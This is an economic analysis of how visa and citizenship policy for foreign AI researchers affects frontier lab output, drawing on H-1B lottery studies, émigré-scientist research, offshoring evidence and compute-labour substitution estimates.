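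The order's legal basis was doubtful, but less so for researchers than for customers. Commerce had long held that using software over the internet was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide on the grounds the letter gave, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. But customers see only a model's answers, while many researchers work with its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. Harvard Law Review thinks giving a foreign person access to weights probably does count as releasing technology. A court could therefore restore customers' access but still let the government keep foreign researchers away from the parts of a model they need for their work.

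Another way to protect foreign researchers is to vet them. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to publish a clear system for vetting foreign staff according to the risk of each job, which would let people work without changing their status. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the order had already mentioned helping AI companies vet their personnel. Vetting might also satisfy officials who worry about espionage, who would be unlikely to give green cards to people they wanted to keep away from the models. A government hostile enough to impose a long ban might refuse immediate citizenship for the same reason, so secure status would help most if researchers already had it when the ban came.

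No published study measures Anthropic's research output during those two weeks in June, and it would be hard to learn from one how much foreign researchers contribute. The order named two models that the company had already finished, so foreign staff could presumably still use its older models, write code or plan experiments. The company was also dealing with angry customers and negotiating with the government, which would have disrupted research even if every employee had been a citizen. And AI research projects often take months. If the order had reduced Anthropic's research output by 15 percent for ten working days, the lab would have lost a day and a half of work, far too little to detect in the release date of its next model.

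## What an added immigrant researcher does for a firm or a team

Hiring a foreign researcher may add less to a frontier lab's research than that person produces, because the lab might otherwise have hired someone nearly as good. It may also add more, if the newcomer improves colleagues' work. Economists have measured both effects, though never at a frontier lab. Much of their evidence comes from H-1B visa lotteries and from the scientists who left Germany in the 1930s and the Soviet Union in the 1990s.

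### How a lottery isolates the effect of a visa

Companies that hire H-1B workers grow faster and patent more than companies that don't. The workers may not be the reason, because a company that is already growing has more reason to recruit abroad. A fair test would compare companies that wanted the same kind of worker, where only some got them, for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects.

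When there are too few visas, the government draws the winners at random. In April 2007 it received 123,480 applications in two days for 65,000 places, so each had a 53 percent chance. Because the draw was random, companies that applied for one worker and lost were on average as promising as those that won. If the winners later employed more people or filed more patents, by a margin too large to be luck, the visa is the likely cause.

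Companies that file many applications complicate this, because they win more visas and are usually bigger to begin with. Doran and colleagues, whose estimate of crowding out came up earlier, deal with the problem by counting only the visas a company owes to luck:

chance wins = visas won − (probability of winning × applications filed)

A company that files four applications, each with a 50% chance of success, should expect two visas. If it gets three, it has one chance win, meaning one visa more than expected. If it gets only one, it has minus one chance wins.

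### Little gain in the small lotteries

Doran and colleagues used the visa lotteries for fiscal 2006 and 2007. In those years the government accepted applications for months and held a lottery only among those that arrived on the day the visas ran out. That left 2,750 companies to compare.

Doran and colleagues estimate that each visa displaces about 1.5 other workers. That seems odd, since one person can hardly do more than one job, but the range of uncertainty includes one, so companies that lost the visa lottery may have filled the same job with someone else. Doran and colleagues also suggest that visa holders might work harder than the people they replace, perhaps in the hope of a green card. Their other methods, which cover more companies but rest on stronger assumptions, give estimates of 0.7 to 1.5 workers displaced per visa.

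They found almost no effect on patents. For companies with ten or fewer employees, the top of the uncertainty range equals about one winner in 190 going from no patents to one over the next eight years. Using several of their methods, they also found no increase among companies that had patented before. Claims for the research tax credit did not clearly rise either.

The types of jobs explain some of this. Most applications listed the occupation as "systems analysis and programming", and the pay was closer to what support specialists and system administrators earn than to what software engineers earn. A company that loses a system administrator in the lottery can usually find another, but it might have much more trouble replacing someone who knows how to keep a large training run from failing.

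### More growth in the large lotteries

In *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025) studied the April 2007 lottery, which about 20,000 companies entered. They linked 13,500 of those companies to census records, which contain employees' places of birth and estimates of whether they have a degree.

Each visa won raised a company's total employment by 0.83 people, including the visa holder. If the visa holder counts as one, employment of other workers fell by 0.17, compared with 1.5 in the smaller lotteries. The 0.83 estimate is imprecise, with a range from about zero to 1.7.

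For research, the kind of workers a company gains matters more than the number. Of the 0.83 workers added per extra visa, 0.29 were immigrants with degrees, 0.10 were US-born graduates, and 0.44 had no degree. An extra visa therefore gave the average company about 0.4 more graduates rather than one. Mahajan and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap is that companies that lost the visa lottery found other ways to hire immigrants. Some winners' candidates may also have taken jobs abroad, and some may have displaced immigrants already at the company.

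The effects were largest at companies with ten or fewer employees, where a visa added one full employee and 0.6 of a graduate. Companies with between ten and a hundred employees gained only about 0.2 of a graduate. At companies with more than a hundred, winning seemed to make no difference, but the lottery is a weak test for them because a company with hundreds of applications wins close to the average share every time.

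Winning visas also made a bigger difference at companies that paid more. A company with average wages that won all its visas grew 6 percent more than one that lost them all. For a company whose wages were one standard deviation above average, the difference was about 17 percent, and it also hired more US-born graduates. This fits the idea that well-paid specialists are hard to replace, and that a company that finds one can expand around that person.

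The government returned losing applications in 2007 without recording them, so Mahajan and colleagues had to use an earlier form to estimate how many applications each company had filed. They therefore repeated the analysis for the 2020 lotteries, for which full records exist. Winners again grew more and were more likely to survive, with no significant change in the number of US-born graduates. Faulty estimates of application numbers are therefore unlikely to have produced the 2007 result.

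### Startups

Startups are closer to AI research than the average H-1B employer is. In *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor*, Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner (2021) followed 1,866 startups through the H-1B lotteries for fiscal years 2008, 2009, 2014 and 2015. All had raised money from outside investors, and most had applied for a single visa.

Of the startups that won every visa they applied for, 49 percent raised further funding in the next three years, compared with 41 percent of those that won none. A win rate one standard deviation higher made a startup 1.4 percentage points more likely to go public or sell for at least $25 million, from a base rate of 10 percent, and increased its number of patents by 5.8 percent.

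The gain in funding came mainly from startups that offered their foreign hires more than the going rate for the job, so cheap labour is a poor explanation. Some of the new hires seem to have been inventing things themselves, because winners had more patents from inventors who were new to the company and whose names were probably Indian or Chinese, the two most common nationalities among new H-1B holders. But winners also had more money, which can pay for other researchers and patent lawyers, so the new hires may not account for the whole increase in patents.

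| | Doran and colleagues | Mahajan and colleagues | Dimmock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, by fiscal year | 2006, 2007 | 2008, checked against 2021 | 2008, 2009, 2014, 2015 |
| Companies in the main analysis | 2,750 that applied on the day visas ran out | About 20,000 that applied for H-1Bs | 1,866 startups with outside funding |
| Change in other employees per visa | −1.5 | −0.17 | Not studied |
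| Change in patents | Close to zero | Not studied | +5.8% for a win rate one standard deviation higher |

### Why the lottery results differ

Chance may explain some of the disagreement over employment. As a check, Doran and colleagues also analysed the 2007 lottery and found that each visa displaced 0.64 other workers. The estimate by Mahajan and colleagues lies within the uncertainty around that figure.

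The companies were also in different positions, and a first specialist is harder to do without than a second or twentieth. In the main 2005 lottery that Doran and colleagues used, 63 percent of the companies had already secured at least one new H-1B worker earlier that year and were competing for one more. In 2007 everyone had to enter the lottery, so a small company that lost might get nobody.

Dimmock and colleagues add that a company with an urgent need would have applied well before the visas ran out, so last-day applications may have been for less important workers. They also note that 4 percent of applications won in one of the earlier lotteries and 98 percent in another, so the first had few winners to compare and the second had few losers. The objection about urgency is plausible but not decisive, because the last-day companies had more patents than earlier applicants and sought visas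 for better-educated, better-paid workers.

The patent results may differ because few small companies in the first study were trying to invent anything, while about a third of the funded startups obtained a patent within three years of a lottery. Fewer than 1 percent of those startups produced half the patents, so an average can reflect a large effect on a few companies and none on the rest.

Together, the lottery results suggest that crowding out depends on how easily a company can find someone else. It is probably close to one for one in routine computing jobs, but it is much lower at small or high-paying companies that need a particular skill.

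### When exceptional scientists arrive

Most skilled immigrants aren't unusually inventive for their education. Hunt (2010), in *Which Immigrants Are Most Innovative and Entrepreneurial*, used a 2003 survey of graduates in the US to compare immigrants by the visa they first arrived on. Those who came as students, trainees or temporary workers patented and published more than the US-born, and former postdoctoral fellows and medical residents did best. Their higher degrees and technical fields explained most of their advantage in patenting, but not all of their advantage in publishing. People who arrived with a green card, usually through a relative, did no better than the US-born.

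Hunt attributes the difference to selection by universities and employers. Citizenship on arrival would not make anyone a better researcher, so the results of a programme for AI researchers would depend heavily on who selected them. A lab choosing between a foreigner and an American with the same doctorate should expect much the same from either.

A few scientists contribute far more than their training would predict, and the best-known evidence on them comes from chemists who fled the Nazis. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, compared the fields of émigrés who came to America with fields where the only German chemists were those who had not. After 1933, patents by US inventors rose 31 percent more in the émigrés' fields and stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

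The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow in America anyway. To rule this out, Moser and colleagues also used the dismissed chemists' pre-1933 work in Germany to predict which American fields they would affect. The Nazis did not choose whom to dismiss based on American demand for chemistry, so growth in those fields is unlikely to be a coincidence. They again found a substantial increase.

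This result is more consistent than it first appears with Borjas and Doran's finding that American mathematicians published less than expected in the Soviet émigrés' specialities. Moser and colleagues found that the émigré chemists drew new people into their fields but did not make the inventors already there more productive. Established Americans thus gained little in chemistry and lost in mathematics. The results seem to differ mainly because chemistry could take on more inventors, whereas mathematics departments had hardly any new posts in the early 1990s.

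The chemistry result is weaker evidence about total American invention than it seems, though, because inventors may have moved from one field to another. Suppose two fields have 100 equally productive inventors each. An émigré arrives in one, and 13 inventors move there from the other. Not counting the émigré, the first field now has 30 percent more inventors than the second, 113 to 87, but the total is still 200. Chemistry as a whole gained if the recruits came from outside it or would otherwise never have become inventors, but a comparison between fields cannot show how many did.

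Patents also don't measure how much inventors help their partners. Dimmock and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bernstein, Diamond and others as part of the evidence that immigrants produce a disproportionate share of American innovation. Bernstein and his co-authors also studied what happens to inventors when a collaborator dies. A sudden death is unrelated to how well the work was going, so if the survivor's patenting falls relative to that of similar inventors who lost nobody, the drop shows how much the partner had helped. Such a drop would overstate what a new hire contributes at first, because the new hire has no long-standing partnerships.

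### Whether newcomers are less well connected

Hiring an immigrant instead of an equally productive American could weaken American science. If the immigrant's contacts are mostly abroad, colleagues in the United States may learn less from the immigrant than they would have from the American. *Does Scientist Immigration Harm US Science?* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) tests this possibility.

They start from a model of the market for scientists, in which each scientist's work also benefits other scientists in the country. Economists call this benefit a spillover. Rearranged, their formula for the change in spillovers when one immigrant arrives is:

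change = immigrant's spillover − (domestic scientists displaced × domestic scientist's spillover)

If each immigrant displaces half a domestic scientist, and a domestic scientist's spillover is worth 10, an immigrant whose spillover is worth 4 reduces total spillovers by 1. An immigrant whose spillover is worth 10 increases them by 5. In the model, an immigrant never displaces more than one scientist across the whole market, so total spillovers cannot fall if immigrants and domestic scientists are equally useful to others.

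Agrawal and colleagues paired each immigrant scientist with a similar domestic one and imagined that the immigrant had taken that person's place. They then counted how often other scientists in the United States cited each of them. The immigrants were cited much less than their domestic counterparts before moving, but equally often afterwards. Exceptional immigrants overtook their counterparts soon after arriving. Immigrants did less well if they came from countries where English is not the main language, or joined universities with many colleagues from their home country.

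This is good evidence against the worry that immigrants are badly connected. It also offers some support for Andrew Ng's argument about hubs, since moving to America made a scientist's work more useful to people there. But citations from the United States are only part of the total, and colleagues in the scientist's home country may have started using the work less.

Agrawal and colleagues count people as immigrants only if they published their first paper abroad, which limits how far the result applies to AI. An Indian student who first published during a doctorate at Stanford counts as domestic. The study therefore covers established scientists who move, but leaves out many of the foreign graduates whom labs most often hire. Those graduates already have American advisers and friends, so poor connections should be even less of a problem for them.

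### How a newcomer changes a team

A newcomer helps a team most by knowing something the others don't, as the Soviet mathematicians did. AI researchers are less likely to bring new knowledge because they read the same papers and often trained at the same universities. A new Carnegie Mellon PhD probably knows much the same things as the team they join. A researcher from a strong Chinese lab may know unpublished ways of training a model with fewer chips, but Chinese exit controls and confidentiality agreements make that knowledge the hardest to bring in.

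Colleagues can also learn from a newcomer. At companies with fewer than 100 employees, Mahajan and colleagues found that recently hired graduates aged 40 or under earned 4 to 5 percent more if their employer did well in the lottery. These recent hires may have learned from the new arrival, or the company may have promoted them as it grew. In those cases, US-born graduates in the same age group who had been there longer earned 5.4 percent less and were 3.6 percentage points more likely to leave. This group made up only about 4 percent of the existing staff, so most people did not lose. But a lab that drives out its experienced researchers could lose knowledge that a newcomer takes years to acquire.

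More applicants also make it easier to fill a specialised job. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* makes this argument about young technology companies, which sometimes need skills so specialised that they cannot find a suitable second choice in the American labour market.

Suppose applicants' suitability for a job is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best of *n* applicants will then score 100 × *n* / (*n* + 1) on average. If an immigrant joins a single American applicant, the expected best score rises from 50 to 67. If the immigrant joins 50 Americans, it rises from 98.04 to 98.08. An extra applicant can therefore improve the hire substantially when the skill is rare, but makes almost no difference when many people can do the job. The even spread understates the value of a larger pool if a few people are far better than everyone else, as many in AI believe.

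Against these gains, the newcomer takes up a post, a manager's time and a share of the lab's chips. How much this costs depends on whether the employer can expand. Mahajan and colleagues show why with a model of a company that employs immigrant and US-born graduates. Hiring an immigrant lets the company produce more, which gives it a reason to hire Americans as well, but it also lets the company use immigrants in their place. In the simplest version, US-born graduates gain if sales respond strongly enough to a lower price:

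- the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent;
- the elasticity of substitution measures how readily the company swaps immigrants for Americans;
- employment of US-born graduates rises if the first number is larger, and falls if the second is.

They took a figure of 2.9 for demand from earlier research and calculated 4.3 for substitution, which implies some displacement among the most similar workers. Employment of young, recently hired US-born graduates fell by an estimated 1.5 percent at the winning companies, but that is too small to distinguish from zero. Demand for the best AI models has been growing so fast that a frontier lab should be better able to expand than these companies were, and a shortage of chips is more likely to limit it than a shortage of customers.

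### What carries over to frontier labs

None of the companies in these studies closely resembles a frontier lab. For most of the companies that Doran and colleagues studied, an additional visa brought in their first foreign worker, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI already employ many people on visas. But the two labs also pay far more than usual for rare skills, and in the other two studies the companies that paid well gained most. For a frontier researcher, the rarity of the skill probably matters more than the number of foreign colleagues, so full crowding out seems unlikely. It is more plausible for an engineer on a team that turns away hundreds of qualified applicants.

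Lottery studies can also overstate crowding out for the field as a whole, because they count the loss when a winning company turns someone away but not the gain when a rival hires that person. Doran and colleagues acknowledge that total employment and patenting could rise in this way even if the company that won the visa gained nothing.

In the version of Leila's case where she comes from a London bank, she produces 105 units of research a year in San Francisco. Suppose that for every two people like her, the lab hires one fewer other researcher, who would have produced 90 units. The lab then loses 45 units of other researchers' work for each person like Leila it hires. If she also helps her colleagues produce another 10 units, the lab's net gain is 70 units. If half of the researchers it turns away do equally good work at another frontier lab, the field loses only 22.5 units of their work,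 and its net gain is 92.5.

A new researcher at a frontier lab mainly teaches people at the same company, because the lab shares much less of what its researchers learn than earlier émigré scientists did. American chemists could read the émigrés' patents, and mathematicians could read Soviet papers. Rival labs may benefit later, when employees change jobs or the lab publishes, but one arrival is unlikely to advance a whole field as the émigré chemists did.

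Secrecy also makes patents a poor measure of what these labs produce. Getting a patent requires publishing the invention, and a lab that has found a cheaper way to train a model usually has more to gain by keeping it secret. The émigré physicists' contribution is much harder to count than the chemists' for a similar reason. Some of the physicists worked on the Manhattan Project, and their results were often classified and rarely patented. The near-zero effect in one lottery study is therefore weak evidence that an added researcher would contribute nothing to a lab, since a researcher could greatly improve a frontier model without adding a patent. The 5.8 percent in the other study does not estimate a speed-up, because a startup could file several patents that do nothing for the frontier.

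A better measure would be how much less computing power a lab needs to reach the same performance after the researcher joins. Labs rarely publish such figures, and even if they did, it would be hard to separate one person's ideas from the team's.

For an able but not exceptional researcher new to frontier work, a reasonable estimate of the net worldwide gain seems to be between half and all of that person's own output, before allowing for any shortage of chips. The lower end assumes substantial crowding out, with few of the displaced people finding similar work. The upper end assumes that labs keep growing, or that the researcher's help to colleagues offsets any remaining displacement. A scientist who draws others into a new line of research could add several times as much. That possibility matters for the estimate, but lottery studies provide little evidence about it because they measure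 averages and such people are rare.

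## What researchers and firms do when entry is refused

When the United States refuses entry to someone a frontier lab wants to hire, worldwide AI progress slows only if that person's next-best job contributes less to it. That job might be in the lab's office abroad, at a rival frontier lab in another country, in less productive AI work, or outside AI. The gain from immediate citizenship depends on the same alternatives. Economists have good evidence on how often companies move jobs abroad, but they know much less about what happens to the people refused entry.

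### Moving the job abroad

Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied what American multinationals did when they could not get the H-1B workers they wanted. She used two visa shortages that, as in the lottery studies, were unrelated to a company's plans.

In fiscal 2004 the annual limit on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Glennon measured each company's dependence on H-1Bs in 2001, when there were enough for everyone, by dividing its applications by its US workforce. Before the limit fell, employment abroad changed in much the same way at dependent companies as at the rest. Afterwards it grew 27 percent more at heavily dependent companies than at those that had not applied for any H-1Bs.

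Glennon's other source was the visa lotteries of April 2007 and April 2008. Companies added about 0.42 jobs at their foreign offices for every visa they wanted and did not get. A company that applied for ten visas and won five would hire about two people abroad. Since she found no change in companies' hiring of Americans, it would grow by about seven people instead of ten.

Companies already operating in at least 15 countries added 0.93 jobs abroad for each visa refused, replacing nearly all the lost positions. Glennon considers the overall average of 0.42 a low estimate, partly because it leaves out offices in countries that were new to the company. In countries where companies already had staff, all the growth was in research and development jobs.

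China, India and Canada gained the most, though other countries gained too. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Glennon suggested that companies hired local people in China and India, while in Canada they may often have hired the people the United States had turned away.

The 0.42 figure counts jobs and does not track people, which matters when estimating the effect on worldwide progress. If a lab loses a candidate to the visa lottery and hires a local engineer in Bangalore instead, the candidate can still do AI research for someone else, so the field could lose nothing. The other 0.58 of a job may not be lost research either. Some of those candidates probably found another employer, or stayed in America on a student's work permit and tried again the next year.

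Google and Meta operate in far more than 15 countries, so the higher figure probably fits them better. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer offices, but they often want a particular person, which gives them good reason to employ her wherever she is allowed to live. Glennon's evidence is about 20 years old, and most of the jobs it covers were less specialised than AI research.

### Where frontier labs do research abroad

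London is the most likely destination. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* reports that Google DeepMind has about 2,000 staff in Britain, and that OpenAI had around 30 researchers in London in February 2026, when it announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside the United States. OpenAI said that its London staff would "own key components" of its frontier research and had already worked on its coding agent, Codex, and on GPT-5.2, according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*.

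OpenAI and Anthropic are both making room for many more staff in London. OpenAI had about 200 staff in the city in April 2026, and RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* gives the new office's capacity as 544. Anthropic had just over 200 people there that month and was planning space for 800, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026). Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026) reports that about 60 of Anthropic's London staff were AI safety researchers.

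Total headcounts overstate how many researchers work abroad, since they include sales, policy and customer support staff. The number of offices is also misleading. Anthropic (2026) lists six in Europe and describes Zurich as focused on research, but the newest, in Milan, is meant to work with Italian companies and developers. Still, a lab needs only one suitable office to keep a researcher it can't bring to California.

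Companies can also employ researchers at an office abroad and then transfer them to the United States on an L-1 visa, usually after a year. The L-1 has no annual limit. If Leila would have reached San Francisco next year anyway, immediate citizenship gives her lab five extra units of research for one year only.

American multinationals still spend 85 percent of their research money at home. Glennon says this is because much of what researchers know is hard to write down and companies want to keep valuable knowledge close to headquarters. A foreign office would also be much less useful if another export-control order like the one in June 2026 cut its researchers off from the models they were hired to improve.

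### Zifan Wang

In 2026 US officials refused Zifan Wang, a research scientist at Meta, the visa stamp he needed to return to California after visiting his family in China (Jain, *US denies reentry to Meta scientist on 'genius visa'*). Wang had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, had studied and worked in the United States for about seven years, and held an O-1, the visa for extraordinary ability. After the refusal, he announced that he was moving to London. Citizenship would have prevented the refusal, because the United States cannot refuse entry to its own citizens.

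Alec Stapp, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, responded that Americans were "brain draining ourselves". That is true of the United States, but the effect on worldwide progress depends on what Wang does in London. NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy* reports that he was moving there to continue his work, but Jain does not say whether he would stay with Meta. If he does, Meta loses only whatever he gained from working near his colleagues. If he joins Google DeepMind, Meta loses a researcher, but the field loses very little. Wang also wrote that he looked forward to meeting people in London who work on AI safety. If he joined a safety group, all of his work would shift from frontier development to safety research.

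His case shows that a refused researcher can move to another city with frontier labs. One case can't show how many do, and a less accomplished researcher might not have had that option.

### Other employers and other work

No study has followed refused AI researchers to their next jobs. The closest evidence concerns skilled workers, many of them in computing, who went to Canada after the first Trump administration tightened H-1B rules in 2017. Brinatti and Guo estimated that Canada received one extra application for permanent residence for every four H-1B petitions the United States denied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets* (2025). Both multinationals and Canadian-owned companies hired more immigrants, so some workers probably changed employers instead of transferring to a Canadian office of the same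 company.

This one in four may overlap with Glennon's 0.42, so adding them would not show that two thirds of refused workers carry on abroad. Someone whose American employer moves her to Toronto, and who then applies for Canadian residence, could appear in both figures. The Canadian estimate also omits everyone who went to Britain, India or China, and doesn't show whether people's new work was as useful as the job they had been refused.

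A researcher with an offer from OpenAI is unlikely to leave AI because of a visa, since another lab would hire her. Leaving is more plausible for people who don't yet have such an offer, like the aspiring safety researcher in Britain who feared losing years to a software job taken for the visa. A new graduate might go home and work for a bank, or spend several years adapting existing models for a retailer. If citizenship brought these people into frontier research, most of their work would add to the worldwide total, but nobody could be sure beforehand that they would be good at it.

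### Whether moving makes people more productive

Refusing researchers entry would slow progress if they got much less done outside America, even if they all found similar work abroad. Evidence for this comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Ruchir Agarwal and his co-authors used it to compare people who had shown equal talent as teenagers, before most of them chose where to study or work.

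Agarwal, Gaulé and Smith (2021) found in *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science* that participants who later migrated to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who migrated elsewhere. In a 2021 article for the IMF, they also report that participants from low-income countries wrote 34 percent fewer mathematics papers and received 56 percent fewer citations than equally talented participants from high-income countries.

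People who were equally talented at 17 may differ in other ways by 25, so a later gap in productivity between those who moved to the United States and those who didn't may not be due entirely to the move. American universities choose among applicants using grades, references and early research, which can differ between students with the same contest result. Students who badly want to be mathematicians may also be more likely to apply there. The distinction matters because if moving a frontier researcher to San Francisco did make her six times as productive, that gain would outweigh almost everything else in the debate.

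Suppose 100 medallists go to the United States and 100 equally talented ones go elsewhere. Sixty of the first group want to be researchers, compared with ten of the second, and every researcher writes 20 papers regardless of location. The first group averages 12 papers per person and the second averages two, a sixfold difference even though location had no effect on anyone.

America might also have turned some of those 60 into researchers by giving them a university place or a job they could not have had elsewhere. That would be a gain for science, but most people who would qualify for immediate citizenship as AI researchers have already chosen a career in research.

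Money seems to be a large part of the barrier for young mathematicians. Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues found in *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* that 66 percent of participants from developing countries dreamed of studying in the United States, but only 25 percent did. They estimate that helping the best foreign students pay for a US education could raise the worldwide scientific output of future cohorts of such students by 42 percent. Scholarships could provide that help, but citizenship would not cover tuition, and the extra research would come many years later.

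People who already do research seem to gain much less than sixfold. In *The Global Race for Talent*, Prato (2025) used European patent records to follow inventors who moved between the European Union and the United States. She matched each one with an inventor who stayed behind and had the same origin, experience and number of patents. The two groups' patenting had followed similar trends before the move, but afterward the migrants filed about 33 percent more patents a year than those who stayed.

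Inventors who moved from Europe to America gained 29 percent, while those who moved from America to Europe gained 40 percent. If America itself made people more inventive, those who left should have done worse. It seems more likely that people move when they find a job that suits them unusually well, in either country. Prato says that the 33 percent increase is not the causal effect of migration. The increase also shrank over the following years.

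A citizenship offer could still let more people take jobs that suit them. But 33 percent is probably a high estimate for someone like Leila, who already works on the same project for the same company.

### Losses at home and knowledge flowing back

Migration also affects the colleagues who stay behind. Prato found that after a co-inventor emigrated, inventors in the home country filed 16 percent more patents per year than inventors whose co-inventors were similar but had stayed. Emigrants kept working with their co-inventors at home, though less often, and could pass on what they learned abroad.

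Prato built a model of Europe and the United States in which inventors decide where to live, learn from the people they meet, and produce innovations. Talented inventors gain most from being near other talented inventors, so the best Europeans tend to move to the United States, the leading economy. The United States gains the work that Europe loses, and the inventors who remain in Europe learn from those who left.

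In the long run, the model assumes, both economies grow as fast as the more innovative one innovates:

growth = the larger of US innovation and European innovation

American innovation produces growth of 1.25 percent a year. Europe grows at the same rate, with 1.14 percentage points coming from its own innovation and 0.11 from technology that spreads from America. An inventor who moves to the United States can therefore raise growth in Europe too, though not at first.

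Prato simulated a doubling of the number of European inventors whom the United States admits each year.

| | After 25 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| US innovation | About 5% higher | About 4% higher than before the change |
| European innovation | About 5% lower | Still lower |
| European growth rate | About 2% lower | About 4% higher |

The long-run gain of 4 percent raises growth only from about 1.25 to 1.30 percent a year. After 25 years Europe is still worse off, and its loss of innovation roughly offsets America's gain. For the next few years of AI, that offset matters more than the eventual benefit.

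The long-run result also depends on assumptions that fit frontier AI badly. In the model, work done in Europe does not directly raise American productivity, but Leila's work in London already belongs to an American lab. The main version also assumes that newcomers do not crowd out local inventors. Finally, the model assumes that knowledge travels freely between countries, which Prato acknowledges may not hold in industries with serious security concerns. A researcher who leaves Paris for OpenAI can't tell her old colleagues how it trains its models, so they would learn much less from her than the inventors in Prato's study learned from colleagues who moved abroad.

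### How much of a national gain is worldwide

The table applies this to four versions of Leila's case. In each, she moves to a frontier lab in San Francisco, and all her output there is added to a count of research done in the United States. That output is 105 units if being in the United States adds 5 percent, or 133 if it adds the 33 percent that Prato measured. The 40 units for less productive AI work are an assumption.

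| What Leila would have done otherwise | Output there | Worldwide share of the US gain, if moving adds 5% | Worldwide share, if moving adds 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company's foreign office | 100 | 5% | 25% |
| Rival frontier lab abroad | 100 | 5% | 25% |
| Less productive AI work | 40 | 62% | 70% |
| Work outside AI | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A mixed group would fall in between. Suppose that of 100 researchers who move, 60 would otherwise have worked in the same company's foreign offices, 15 at rival labs abroad, 15 in less productive AI work and ten outside AI. The worldwide gain would then be 23 percent of the American gain if moving adds 5 percent to their output, and 39 percent if it adds 33 percent. The mix is a guess, though 60 lies within Glennon's range of roughly 40 to 90. It seems reasonable to count between a fifth and two fifths of an apparent national gain as a worldwide gain,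 before allowing for crowding out or a shortage of chips. The ten people from outside AI account for nearly half of the 23 percent, which would fall to about 13 percent if they too had come from foreign offices.

The total amount of research is the same whether the alternative is a Chinese lab or a European one, but who gains is different. With the 5 percent benefit, America's lead over China grows by 205 units if Leila leaves a Chinese lab in Beijing, but by only 105 if she leaves a European-owned lab, because China then loses nobody.

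The arrival date of the best model could also change by more than one would expect from the change in total research. Suppose Leila's old lab, in Beijing or Paris, is well behind the leader, and only 30 of her 100 units reach the leader, through published papers. If she joins the leading lab, it gets all 105 units of her new output instead of 30. That is a gain of 75 units, about 70 percent of her new output, although the world's total research has risen by only five.

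## How much frontier progress depends on researchers rather than computing power

Hiring 10 percent more researchers would probably not make a frontier lab's models improve 10 percent faster. The new researchers would share the same chips and repeat some of their colleagues' work. They would also contribute mainly by improving methods, while the rest of progress comes from larger training runs. Economists have only rough estimates of how much each of these factors reduces the gain, and AI systems that do research are changing the size of these effects.

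### How people and chips combine

The equation for research that came up earlier had a single input, which was labour in Charles Jones's version and compute in a later one. A fuller equation has both:

dA/dt = θ × F(K, L)^λ × A^(1−β)

As before, A is the efficiency of the best algorithms, λ accounts for duplicated work, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. K is research compute, L is research labour, and F combines the two into one measure of research effort. The constant θ sets the scale.

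People who disagree about the importance of compute mostly disagree about F. F depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is high, researchers and compute are substitutes, perhaps because a larger staff can design better experiments and so needs fewer of them. If σ is low, they are complements, so every promising idea needs a test that uses a lot of compute, and extra researchers mostly wait.

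Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 100 units of research compute, both contribute equally to research effort, and research effort starts at 100. The table shows research effort after the lab hires more people without getting more chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | With 110 researchers | With 200 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 105 | 150 |
| 1 | 105 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 104 | 108 |
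| 0 (perfect complements) | 100 | 100 |

The elasticity makes a big difference when the staff doubles, but very little when it grows by 10 percent, unless people and chips are almost perfect complements. Most of the debate about compute concerns what would happen if AI multiplied research labour many times over while the number of chips stayed fixed. Citizenship would add much less labour, so the weight of researchers in research effort (one half in the example) usually matters more than the elasticity.

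A lab's spending is a rough guide to how much its research depends on researchers rather than computing power. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab divides its budget to get as much research as possible, 1 percent more of any input raises research effort by roughly 1 percent times that input's share of the budget. If it didn't, the lab could get more research by moving money from one input to another. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. On that basis, 10 percent more researchers would raise research effort by about 3 percent.

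The 3 percent figure is too low if visa rules stop a lab from hiring people it would gladly employ at its usual pay, because an added researcher would then be worth more than their salary. It is too high if spending on chips has grown faster than payroll since 2024. With salaries at a fifth of the budget, the gain would be about 2 percent.

### An estimate from four labs

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity at frontier labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They looked at how labs responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If chips can easily replace people, a lab should respond by using far more compute per employee. If they can't, the ratio should hardly change. The equation they estimated was:

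ln(K / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

Here w is pay and r is the price of compute. If the price of compute halves while pay stays the same, a lab will use about six times as much compute per employee if the elasticity is 2.58, and the same amount as before if it is zero.

One study estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between researchers and compute, which would make them strong substitutes. It compared each lab with itself over time, using 27 firm-years of data (one lab in one year each) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

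Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, because the amount of compute may be the wrong measure. As the best models grow, an experiment near their size needs more compute every year. They therefore divided research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. This elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

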